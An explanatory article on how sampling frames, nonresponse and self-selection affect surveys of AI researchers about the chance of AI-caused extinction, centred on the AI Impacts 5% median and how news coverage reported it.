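# Sampling, nonresponse and self-selection in surveys of scientists about AI risk

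## What lies between a population of scientists and a survey figure?

Surveys of scientists about AI risk ask researchers how likely they think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. News reports often present the results as the opinion of scientists in general. But only a small fraction of the world's scientists answer these surveys, so this reading assumes that the rest would have given similar answers overall. Survey methodologists have standard terms for the people who are missing from a survey and for the errors their absence can cause.

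One widely quoted figure, 5%, comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts sent to authors at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round, which included a question about how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, so at least half of the people who answered gave that number or a higher one.

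Whom does the 5% describe? The Independent's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* credited it to "scientists", and FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) spoke of a "survey of scientists". AI Impacts had invited only people who had published at one of six AI conferences and journals. (The Independent also wrote that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or something as bad. In the paper that 48% is a share of the optimists alone, the respondents who thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones. Among all respondents the share was 57.8%.)

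### One scientist's path to the figure

Imagine a biochemist who trains neural networks to predict protein shapes. Her opinion can fail to reach the final figure at several points.

The researchers who run a survey first decide on its target population, which is everyone the result is meant to describe. If they choose all active research scientists in a country, anyone doing such work there belongs to it. If they choose AI researchers, whether a particular scientist belongs depends on how they define the term. Leaving her out by definition causes no error in the survey itself, but a reader who applies the figure to her anyway makes one. A Statistics Canada diagram uses a separate name, the "inferential population", for the wider group about which someone wants to draw a conclusion.

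The researchers then need a sampling frame, the list from which they invite people. In 2023 the list held authors who had published at the six venues during 2022. The biochemist is not on it if her work came out in a biology journal, or at one of the conferences a year earlier. The error that results when a frame leaves out part of the target population is called coverage error. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the frame left out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on AI and ethics. Her objection applies if the target population includes people who study the ethics of AI. Adding them could raise, lower or not change the 5%, depending on what they would have answered. A frame can also include people the researchers have no way to contact. AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names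 and found e-mail addresses for 20,066.

Next, researchers choose whom to invite from their list of scientists, called the frame. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors on its list, and in 2023 to everyone whose address it could find. Leaving aside the authors without an address, both were probability samples, in which every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. That chance was one half in 2022 and a certainty in 2023. Inviting only half introduces sampling error, because a different random half would have produced a slightly different figure. Researchers can also stratify the sample by dividing the frame into groups, such as disciplines, and sampling each one separately. An opt-in sample involves no random draw. People volunteer or come across an open call, so nobody can state the chance that a particular scientist would take part.

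Unit nonresponse occurs when an invited scientist does not take the survey at all, either because the invitation never reaches her or because she declines it. In 2023, 1,607 e-mails bounced or failed, and an unknown number presumably sat unread in spam folders. A scientist who starts the survey may still skip the extinction question or leave before she reaches it, which is item nonresponse. A question can also have a low count because not everyone was asked it. Of the 2,778 people who took part in 2023, only 1,321 answered the wording behind the 5% figure, mainly because AI Impacts had randomly assigned the others to different wordings. Skipping might remove a particular kind of person from the results, but random assignment does not.

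The response rate is the share of eligible invited people who answered. *Standard Definitions* (2023), the manual of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives six versions of it, which differ in how they treat partly completed questionnaires and people whose eligibility is unknown. One of its example rules counts a questionnaire as complete if the person answered more than 80% of the questions and as partial if they answered 50% to 80%. AAPOR wants researchers to set such rules before they collect data.

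AI Impacts calculated its 2023 response rate of 15% by dividing its 2,778 respondents by the 18,459 working addresses. Counting only those who reached the last question gives 14%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The bounced addresses arguably belong in the denominator too, because AAPOR treats undeliverable post to a named person as a failure to locate that person, who may well still be eligible. Including them gives 13.8%, and dividing by all the names collected gives 12.7%. These differences are small, but different counting methods can produce larger ones between surveys.

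### Sampling error and bias

Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose half of a large population would give an answer of 5% or more. In a random sample of 149 people, the number who answered this extinction question in 2022, the share giving such an answer will be within about 8 percentage points of the true share 19 times out of 20. With a random sample of 1,321, it will be within about 3 points equally often.

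Bias does not shrink in this way. Nonresponse bias is the gap between the respondents' average answer and the average that everyone invited would have given. *Establishment survey participation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of surveys of employers, estimates it in just this way, by subtracting the full sample's figure from the respondents' figure. A little algebra shows what the gap consists of. Let m be the share of invited people who did not answer, R the average among those who did, and N the average that the others would have given. The average for everyone invited is then (1 − m) × R + m × N. Subtracting that from R leaves

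nonresponse bias = m × (R − N)

Nonresponse bias equals the share of people who did not answer times the difference between the average for those who answered and the average for those who did not.

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 scientists, the 150 who answer give extinction an average probability of 12%, and the 850 who don't would have given an average of 6%. The average for all 1,000 would be 6.9%, so the published figure of 12% is 5.1 points too high, which is 0.85 × (12 − 6). If the survey invited 10,000 scientists who behaved the same way, 1,500 would answer and their average would still be 12%. If individual answers varied as widely as they did in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the margin of error would fall from about 3.7 points to about 1.2, but the published figure would still be 5.1 points too high.

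*Attenuating the nonresponse bias in hunting bag surveys* found the same thing in a simulated population of 10,000 hunters, most of whom had shot nothing and some of whom did not answer the survey. In one setting, the respondents' average overstated the true average by about 34%. Sampling a twentieth of the hunters instead of half would not have changed that error.

A low response rate does not prove that a survey is biased. In the formula, the bias is zero if the 850 scientists who did not respond would also have said 12%. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes a test in which the Pew Research Center ran its usual five-day survey, which had a 25% response rate, alongside a slower and more rigorous one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons. The same report cites Groves and Peytcheva's compilation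 of 59 studies, which found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias.

That is only partly reassuring for surveys about AI. Miller, Fakhouri and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Review of Nonresponse Bias Studies in Federally Sponsored Surveys*, collected 165 studies from the United States. Only three reported a response rate below 20%, so most of that evidence comes from surveys with far higher response rates. At a response rate of 15%, m is 0.85, and the published average is off by 85% of whatever difference exists between respondents and nonrespondents. Miller and colleagues also note that bias can differ between estimates within one survey. A sample of AI authors could represent the views of AI authors well on when a machine will fold laundry but poorly on extinction.

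The formula applies to averages, and the 5% is a median. A median of at least 5% means that at least half of the answers were 5% or higher. The share of such answers is a kind of average, so we can use the formula to ask how far it would move if everyone invited had replied.

### Why extinction questions are exposed

Survey estimates on many topics can eventually be checked against better data. Belgium's national health interview survey, with a response rate of 61.4%, produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than the one from the Belgian census, which 96.5% of people answered. There is no census of what scientists believe about human extinction from AI, and later events will not reveal what the 85% who did not respond thought in 2023.

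Researchers can compare respondents with nonrespondents on facts available for both, such as country or employer. The *Statistical Standards* of the US National Center for Education Statistics recommend such comparisons but warn that these traits are often only weakly related to the substantive answers. A sample can therefore match its sampling frame on gender, region and seniority and still include too many or too few people worried about AI.

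Interest in the topic could more plausibly make respondents unrepresentative in a survey about AI risk than in one about office equipment. A scientist who has spent years thinking about AI catastrophe has a reason to complete a fifteen-minute questionnaire about the future of AI, if she can guess what is in it. She may also hold an unusual view of the risk. In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the extinction questions was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought about it little. Selection can also favour unconcerned people, if those who find the subject silly enjoy saying so or if worried people distrust the organisers. Methodologists can express the net effect as a selection ratio, which is the response rate of concerned people divided by that of unconcerned people. A ratio of 1 means that both groups are equally likely to reply.

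Abraham and colleagues, as summarised by the National Research Council, found that Americans who do voluntary work answer surveys more often than those who do not. Surveys with low response rates therefore tend to contain too many volunteers. The usual remedy is weighting, which counts some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. It fails here because volunteers answer more readily even within each demographic group. If the women who reply are volunteers, giving women's answers more weight still leaves out the women who do not volunteer. Concern about AI could affect who responds in the same way, and no list of authors records who is concerned, so these lists cannot supply the information needed to weight for it.

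### Whose belief, and whether it is right

Critics of these surveys often confuse the objection that the respondents do not represent scientists with the objection that scientists cannot foresee what AI will do. Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University made the second objection in a New Scientist article that the website OODA Loop reproduced, saying that surveys of AI experts "don't have a good track record" as forecasts. Torres may well be right, but a better sample would not help, because sampling, nonresponse and self-selection affect whose beliefs a survey records, not whether those beliefs are true.

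Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, write that as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting, and that changes in wording that should not matter shifted the answers considerably. AI Impacts sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but considers them worth hearing because many people had assumed that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction. A survey can refute that assumption about researchers' beliefs even if every respondent is wrong about the future, provided that the people who answered resemble those who did not.

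A survey can accurately measure what scientists expect even if their forecasts are wrong, as two results from the 2023 AI Impacts survey illustrate. The respondents' combined estimate gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but gave an even chance of every occupation becoming fully automatable only by 2116. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, and at least one of the dates is probably far from correct. If all 20,066 authors had replied, AI Impacts would have known more exactly what the field expected, but the dates would have stayed just as far apart if the nonrespondents held similar views.

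## Which scientists have been asked about AI risk?

The most widely quoted surveys about AI risk sampled AI researchers. The organisers built their lists in different ways, so a scientist can be on one list but not another.

AI Impacts invited authors from two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to its 2016 and 2022 surveys. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group ran a short pilot that offered money to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50. The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes that round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the group's 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

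Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) also sampled from NeurIPS and ICML for *Forecasting AI Progress*. They wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings, mostly in autumn 2019, and 524 replied. They also wrote to the 352 people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey, and 84 replied. The four AI Impacts rounds and the main survey by Zhang and colleagues had 5,972 respondents in total, but some people were probably counted more than once, because someone who published regularly at NeurIPS could have been invited to all five.

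Other teams started from databases of papers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) used arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before journal publication. They took papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories (AI, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language). These papers had 165,226 different authors, and the team wrote to 99,516 of them, picked at random. Bao and colleagues (2025) used Web of Science, a database of published research, and wrote only to corresponding authors, the people named on papers as the contact. O'Donovan and colleagues put that survey's response rate at 8%. With 2,352 respondents, that implies about 29,000 invitations.

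The Pew Research Center (2025) compared the public's views with those of 1,013 people it called AI experts. The NLP Community Metasurvey (2022) covered researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language.

In the table, a dash marks a detail that is unconfirmed.

| Survey | Year | Frame | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Payment | Extinction or catastrophe question |
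|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | – | 352 | Above 15% | – | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019–20 | NeurIPS and ICML authors, 2018 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | – | Yes |
| NLP Community Metasurvey | 2022 | NLP researchers | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors (random half) | – | 738 | – | – | Yes |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Authors at six AI venues, 2022 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% | $50 | Yes |
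| O’Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | Authors in four arXiv categories, 2020–24 | 99,516 | 4,260 analysed | 7.6% started, 4.3% analysed | None | Open question about the greatest worry |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | – | 1,580 | – | – | Yes |
| Bao and colleagues | 2025 (published) | Corresponding authors in Web of Science | About 29,000 (implied) | 2,352 | 8% | – | – |
| Pew Research Center | 2025 (published) | "AI experts" | – | 1,013 | – | – | – |

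Response rates are not all calculated the same way. O'Donovan and colleagues based their 7.6% rate on the 7,595 people who started their questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 of those, or 4.3% of the people invited. They describe their rate as in line with the 8% reported by Bao and colleagues, but that depends on whether Bao and colleagues also counted people who started but didn't finish. The response rate for the 2023 AI Impacts survey is nearly the same whichever way it is calculated.

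### People missing from the lists

O'Donovan and colleagues meant to include scientists from other fields who apply AI methods, and about a quarter of their respondents said that their job involved AI only somewhat, slightly or not at all. They could have invited a biochemist who trains neural networks to predict protein shapes if she had posted a paper in arXiv's machine learning category, even if the AI Impacts list missed her. A biochemist who studies the same proteins without neural networks would probably not be on either list.

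Grace and colleagues report that when AI Impacts expanded its survey from two AI venues to six, the authors it added had similar opinions to those it would have invited anyway. Adding another general AI conference would therefore probably change little. The comparison is weaker evidence about researchers who publish only at specialist conferences on computer vision, language or robotics, because none of those is among the six, and it provides no evidence about biologists.

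The period that a list covers also affects who is on it. AI Impacts invited people who had published during a single year, which favours those who publish often. The four-year period that O’Donovan and colleagues chose takes in more occasional authors, and also more people who have since left the field. Length of career could affect the results too. In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI. Among people who had spent at least ten years in their current field the share was 51.4%, and among those with at least twenty years it was 48%. A list with more veterans on it might therefore produce a somewhat lower figure. (AI Impacts concluded that seniority made little difference. It also sorted people by citations, and there the pattern is less clear: those with more than 10,000 citations came out at 56.3%, close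 to the overall figure.)

Inviting only corresponding authors could shift the mix of scientists in a similar way, if the corresponding author tends to be the senior member of a team. O'Donovan and colleagues also wrote to co-authors, and thought that doing so made a negligible difference to response rates. But corresponding authors and co-authors could reply equally often and still disagree about AI.

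Any list of authors leaves out people who do not publish, including engineers at AI companies who train or test systems without writing papers about them. O'Donovan and colleagues chose arXiv partly because researchers in firms and the public sector use it, yet 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. They also describe AI research as rapidly moving into private hands. If companies publish less of their work as that happens, lists of authors will cover a shrinking share of the people who build AI.

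AI Impacts could not reach some published researchers because it found no address for them or its invitation bounced. People who have recently changed jobs are presumably overrepresented in this group, including students who lost their university address when they left for a company.

English-only surveys also exclude some scientists. O'Donovan and colleagues offered their questionnaire only in English, and they note that the people on their list had also published in English. Of the respondents who named a country, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. AI Impacts reports that in its 2023 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a higher median chance of extinction or disempowerment than the rest. If researchers who publish in Chinese or Japanese hold similar views, surveys based on English-language lists understate concern among AI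 researchers worldwide. That is a big assumption, since someone who studied in Beijing and publishes at NeurIPS may have little in common with someone who publishes only in Chinese journals.

### Different questions about catastrophe

Even surveys that reached similar people used different questions. The 5% from AI Impacts came from a question about "future AI advances" in general. Another of the three versions used in 2023 added a time limit of 100 years, and its median was also 5%. The third was about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and its median was 10%. Logically, these outcomes should be no more likely to result from loss of control than from AI advances of any kind, so the wording itself seems to have raised the answers.

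The averages were much higher than the medians: 16.2% for the general version, 14.4% for the one with a time limit and 19.4% for the one about control. A minority of respondents gave very large numbers, which raise an average but barely change a median. A news report could correctly give either 5% or 16% for the same respondents and question.

Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey also answered a broader question. Respondents were told to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, the same as in 2016. But Zhang and colleagues asked 373 people almost the same question between those two surveys and got a median of 2%.

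All three surveys drew on NeurIPS and ICML authors, so a difference in sampling frame is unlikely to be the main explanation for the lower figure. The definition of advanced AI may have contributed. Most people in Zhang and colleagues' survey read about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts described machines that beat human workers at every task, which respondents may have found more dangerous. The lower figure may also reflect differences in who chose to reply.

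The NLP Community Metasurvey asked whether respondents agreed that AI might plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "on the level of all-out nuclear war", and 36% did, according to IFLScience. This figure is a share of people, whereas the 5% from AI Impacts is a probability, so the two cannot be compared directly. Someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% might well call it plausible. Some respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war and wrote that they would have agreed with milder wording. The survey's organisers concluded that 36% understates how many were seriously concerned about harm from AI.

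### Surveys beyond AI research

None of the surveys in the table separately sampled physicists, biologists, chemists or social scientists and included questions to them about extinction. Some polls cover scientists more broadly, but their questions may be about other topics. In June 2026, Nature published a poll of 1,907 scientists. According to BizPac Review (2026), 63% thought the risks of using AI tools to analyse data and scientific literature outweighed the benefits, though almost 60% believed they would fall behind without such tools. Almost 48% felt negative about AI, 30% felt positive and 22% were neutral.

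These results concern the respondents' own work and their general feelings about AI. A chemist may use a chatbot every day and still think extinction from AI is a serious possibility, or object to its invented references without expecting AI to kill anyone. The poll therefore could not fill the gap left by the surveys of AI authors, even if its 1,907 respondents were perfectly typical of scientists.

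Learned societies can survey their members, but these surveys reach only people who have joined. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey that asked 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about the direction of their own field. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work. Asked about priorities, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

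Studies of chosen experts sometimes ask more directly about catastrophe. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 272 international experts assessed risks from AI using the Delphi method, in which panellists give estimates over several rounds and see how the others answered. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for 5 of 24 categories of risk, even if society adopted practical safeguards over the next five years. The harms included authoritarian takeover, so "catastrophic" covered more than extinction. Organisers of Delphi studies normally pick panellists for their knowledge of the subject, which is sensible for ranking risks but cannot show what an average scientist in any discipline believes.

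The Institute for Security and Technology asked national security experts, who are not a sample of scientists either, about catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 10 million people. Forty percent of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause one by 2050. People outside AI research are evidently willing to give numerical answers to such questions. However, the threshold is far below extinction, so their answers should not be compared with the AI Impacts figure.

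### How AI authors become "scientists"

Some news coverage of the 2023 AI Impacts survey obscured its narrow sampling frame. Gizmodo accurately described the respondents as "2,778 scientists who had published peer-reviewed AI studies". Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* identified them as AI researchers in the article but only as "researchers" in the headline. The Independent and FOX 9 attributed the result to "scientists". Neither label looks like an error, since AI authors are scientists in a broad sense, but a reader who sees only the headline can't tell that AI Impacts never set out to survey biologists or physicists.

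News coverage can misreport a survey's numbers as well as who answered it. Semafor wrote that a majority thought there was a 5% chance, but that majority had given a chance of 5% or more, and some had given far more. IFLScience's headline also broadened the group surveyed, calling respondents to the NLP Community Metasurvey "AI researchers".

### Would other scientists be more or less worried?

Coverage error follows the same arithmetic as nonresponse bias, with the people missing from the list in place of those who did not answer.

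Suppose a country has 100,000 scientists, and 2,000 of them are on a list of AI authors. All 2,000 answer the extinction question, and their average is 16.2%, as in the 2023 survey. If the other 98,000 would have averaged 8 points lower, the average for all scientists is about 8.4%. If they would have averaged 8 points higher, it is about 24%. In both cases the AI authors' average is off by 7.8 points, almost the full difference between the two groups, because so few scientists are on the list. More replies from AI authors would not show which case is closer to the truth.

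Other scientists might give a lower or a higher figure. Most have presumably spent less time thinking about advanced AI and may never have met the arguments that it is dangerous, which could lower their estimates. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group, but they were all AI authors. A geologist who has thought little about AI may rely on news reports or films, and could easily give a higher figure.

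AI researchers' careers also depend on AI, which might make them reluctant to believe that it is dangerous. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 9% of respondents thought that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% in a survey of the UK public. If scientists in other fields are closer to the public than to AI researchers, they may be more worried. But people who are enthusiastic about a technology can also think it very risky. Bao and colleagues found that 40.9% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public. Views on whether AI is good or bad overall do not reliably predict how someone would answer a question about extinction.

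O'Donovan and colleagues cite another prediction, from sociologists of technology, that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step away. This suggests that scientists outside AI would give more confident answers than AI researchers, but not whether they would be confident that extinction is impossible or that it is a real danger.

The answer may also differ between disciplines. A virologist knows how hard it is to turn a pathogen into a weapon, and might find warnings about AI-designed diseases either far-fetched or plausible. An economist may think first about jobs and a physicist about nuclear weapons. A survey of one discipline would not show what scientists in the others think, and the average for all scientists would depend on how many people work in each. Surveys that cover many disciplines are feasible, and the SciOPS panel of US academic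 scientists is one possible model. Until one of them includes a question about extinction, the 5% could be too high or too low for scientists in general.

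## Are worried researchers more likely to answer?

People tend to answer surveys about things that matter to them. Robert Groves, Eleanor Singer and Amy Corning (2000), in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation*, treated this as one case of a more general pattern. Features of a request, such as its topic, payment, length and the organisation that sends it, can each make a person more or less likely to agree. How much a feature matters depends on the person and on how prominent the request makes it. One scientist might take a survey because she is afraid of AI, another might take it because it pays $50, and a third might refuse because he distrusts the organisers. The topic can attract worried people only if they know or guess what it is when they decide whether to take part.

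In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko (2004) tested whether people are more likely to answer surveys on topics that interest them. They sampled from lists that indicated people's likely interests, such as lists of teachers, new parents and political donors, and varied the survey topic. The odds of cooperating were about 40% higher when the topic matched a person's likely interests. At that ratio, if 15% of uninterested people answered a survey, just under 20% of interested people would.

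That difference is modest, though it could be larger for human extinction, which some AI researchers work on full time and others regard as science fiction. People can also be interested in a topic without being worried about it. A teacher, for example, may answer a survey about schools because she thinks the schools are excellent. Interest in AI risk raises the reported figure only if interested people give higher numbers than the rest.

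### Researchers who refused

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey of AI experts that asked about existential catastrophe, and they published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, refused to take part. He told them that the questionnaire was biased and that it was misguided to discuss imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He would presumably have put the chance of catastrophe close to zero, so his refusal kept a low number out of their average.

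Müller and Bostrom approached four groups, which differed greatly in how many people answered and how worried they were.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Average chance of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
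| 100 of the most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |

Respondents were more worried in groups with higher response rates. This is what we would expect if worried researchers were more likely to answer, but it does not show that they answered more often than unworried colleagues in the same group. People who attend a conference on artificial general intelligence may be more worried than other researchers, whether or not they take surveys.

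The uneven response rates still affected the combined result. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. Müller and Bostrom's average for all respondents was 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would have lowered it to about 12%.

They also tried to find out what nonrespondents thought by pursuing 11 from one group and 17 from another. One person in the first group answered, and two in the second. Three answers cannot show whether the other 25 people agreed with Dreyfus, were busy or had never read the e-mails.

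Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and declined to take part. Like Dreyfus, he objected to assumptions he saw in the questions, telling Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity.

In 2024 AI Impacts added a link that let people say quickly why they did not want to take the survey. It had invited tens of thousands of people, and 12 replied. Two of them wanted, among other motives, to prevent consequences that they expected from such research. They mentioned advocacy for slowing AI progress, and attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Even the other replies are hard to interpret. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, points out that someone who "doesn't have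 time" might have found the time if she had been more concerned about AI. (Grace wrote this before AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 round.)

There is also some evidence that worried researchers are unusually eager to take part. A handful of people wrote to AI Impacts to check that colleagues with an interest in AI safety had received their invitations. Grace thinks that researchers who work on preventing an AI catastrophe probably take the survey more often than others, but she doubts that there are enough of them to change the main result.

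### How the 2023 survey worked

The 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate, is the best one for testing whether worried researchers are more likely to answer, because AI Impacts published the most detail about it. Most invitees received an announcement on 10 October, an invitation on 15 October and four reminders over the following eight days. The survey closed on 24 October, so anyone away for those nine days missed it.

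The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It offered $50 or an equivalent donation to charity for a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes. According to the theory, both choices should reduce the topic's effect on who responds, because a vague description makes the topic less prominent and payment attracts people who have no interest in the topic.

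The invitation e-mails did not fully conceal that the survey covered AI risk. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the e-mails contained links to earlier rounds, some of the organisers' names, and their affiliations with AI Impacts and the universities of Oxford and Bonn. Many researchers had taken an earlier round, and others could have read about one in the news. The survey also went out a few months after two widely reported open letters about the dangers of AI, so some recipients may have expected questions about catastrophe in any survey on the future of the field.

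About half of the respondents got the general wording of the question about extinction or disempowerment, and a quarter got each of the other two wordings. The table shows their answers alongside those to the broader question about long-run outcomes, combining figures from the two versions of the paper by Grace and colleagues.

| Question | Answers | Median | Average | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
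| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, e.g. extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The survey assigned the first three wordings at random, so the differences between their results cannot come from worried people choosing one question over another. The 2022 round used the first two wordings and produced the same medians, with averages of 15.7% and 20.5%. Bias in who takes the survey could have affected every row in both years, so agreement between the rows is not evidence against such bias.

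### Comparing people who answered with people who did not

The organisers of these surveys could not ask nonrespondents for their opinions, but they could look up public facts about them. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, did this for the first AI Impacts round. They had written to 1,634 authors in 2016 and received 352 responses, or 21%. They then compared 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen nonrespondents. (The paper gives both 352 and 406 as the number of respondents.)

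Women made up 5.4% of the respondents and 10% of the nonrespondents. On average, the nonrespondents had also spent longer in the field (11.1 years against 8.6) and had more citations (4,528 against 2,741). All three differences are statistically significant. Grace and colleagues described them as small, though a 65% gap in average citations is not obviously small. The two groups had studied in similar parts of the world. The team concluded that the traits it measured could not have caused a large bias, but that unmeasured traits might have.

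Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2019 survey. Respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work in universities, and they had lower h-indexes. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each.) Men made up 91% of respondents and 89% of nonrespondents. The team saw no sign of a serious bias.

Zhang and colleagues wrote again to the people who had answered the 2016 survey. Of those who replied, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the team took other traits into account.

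For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. They found that four groups answered less often than others.

| Group | Rate of answering, compared with others | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% | Same 5% median on extinction as academics |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
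| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59.0% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, against 57.8% of everyone |
| Researchers from Asia | 84% | Median of 10% on extinction, against 5% for Europe and North America |

The percentages in the published paper are calculated in two ways. The figures for industry and women compare their share of respondents with their share of nonrespondents, while the other two compare a group's response rate with the overall rate. At a response rate of 15% the difference is small, since 66% on the first measure is about 70% on the second. It is also unclear which group the figure for Asia describes. Grace and colleagues apply it to "people in Asia", but AI Impacts applies it to people who took their first degree there, many of whom now work elsewhere.

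None of these gaps could have inflated the median much. Only about one in ten authors were women, so even a large difference in their answers would have had little effect. Industry researchers and highly cited authors gave much the same answers as everyone else. The shortage of researchers from Asia would, if anything, have made the result too low. Of the respondents who forecast when machines would outperform people at every task and said where they had studied, 39% had taken their first degree in Asia. If this group responded at 84% of the usual rate, it made up about 46% of the authors invited. Weighting the sample to match would then give more influence to this group, whose median was 10%.

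If 7% of the 369 respondents were women, only about 26 women responded, so the percentages are also rough. A slightly different random sample could have put their relative rate below 50%, or close to 100%. The finding is more believable because the 2016 comparison showed a difference in the same direction.

A bigger problem is that all these calculations use only the answers of people who took the survey. Industry researchers who answered had the same median as academics who answered, but this does not show what the industry researchers who did not answer believed. Some may have declined because they found the subject ridiculous, and others because they did not want to criticise their employer's products.

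Suppose that in every country and type of workplace, half of the authors are worried about AI, and 20% of the worried authors respond but only 10% of the others do. The response rate will be 15% and a demographic check will reveal no bias, but two thirds of the respondents will be worried because the selection ratio is 2.

### People who opened the survey and left

If unconcerned researchers objected to questions about extinction, some of them would presumably start the survey and then give up. But in 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey (2,650 of 2,778). On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The question about long-run outcomes was the only one that respondents couldn't skip, so anyone who refused to answer it had to leave the survey.

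AI Impacts works out a worst case in which the least worried 5% of respondents left before the end, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the last question about extinction. The true medians would then lie at about the 47th and 45th percentiles of the published answers, which are both still 5%. This is a convincing argument that dropout among people who started answering did not produce the 5% median.

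It leaves out the 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing, 15% of the 3,270 who opened it. They could see no more than three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction, so AI Impacts thinks many left before they reached the subject. That is plausible, since people often open a link on a phone and forget about it. But the group is large enough to matter. If all 492 would have put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome below 5%, the share of people giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to about 49%, and the median would drop just below 5%. This is an extreme assumption, but the published figures do not rule it out.

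Dropout was also much higher in 2022, when Grace and colleagues report that only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished. The reassurance about dropout therefore applies to 2023 but not to the whole survey series. Still, the median estimates of extinction risk were the same in both years. If many unconcerned people had dropped out in 2022, we would expect the medians to have fallen in 2023, when almost everyone finished.

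AI Impacts also argues from the low dropout rate that not many people refused the invitation because they expected questions about extinction. If many had, it reasons, more of those who started should have left when they reached such questions. The low dropout rate is weaker evidence for this conclusion. People who strongly dislike the subject and guess what is coming never start, so they cannot drop out. Those who do start have already spent some time on the survey by the time they reach these questions, and they have $50 to gain by finishing.

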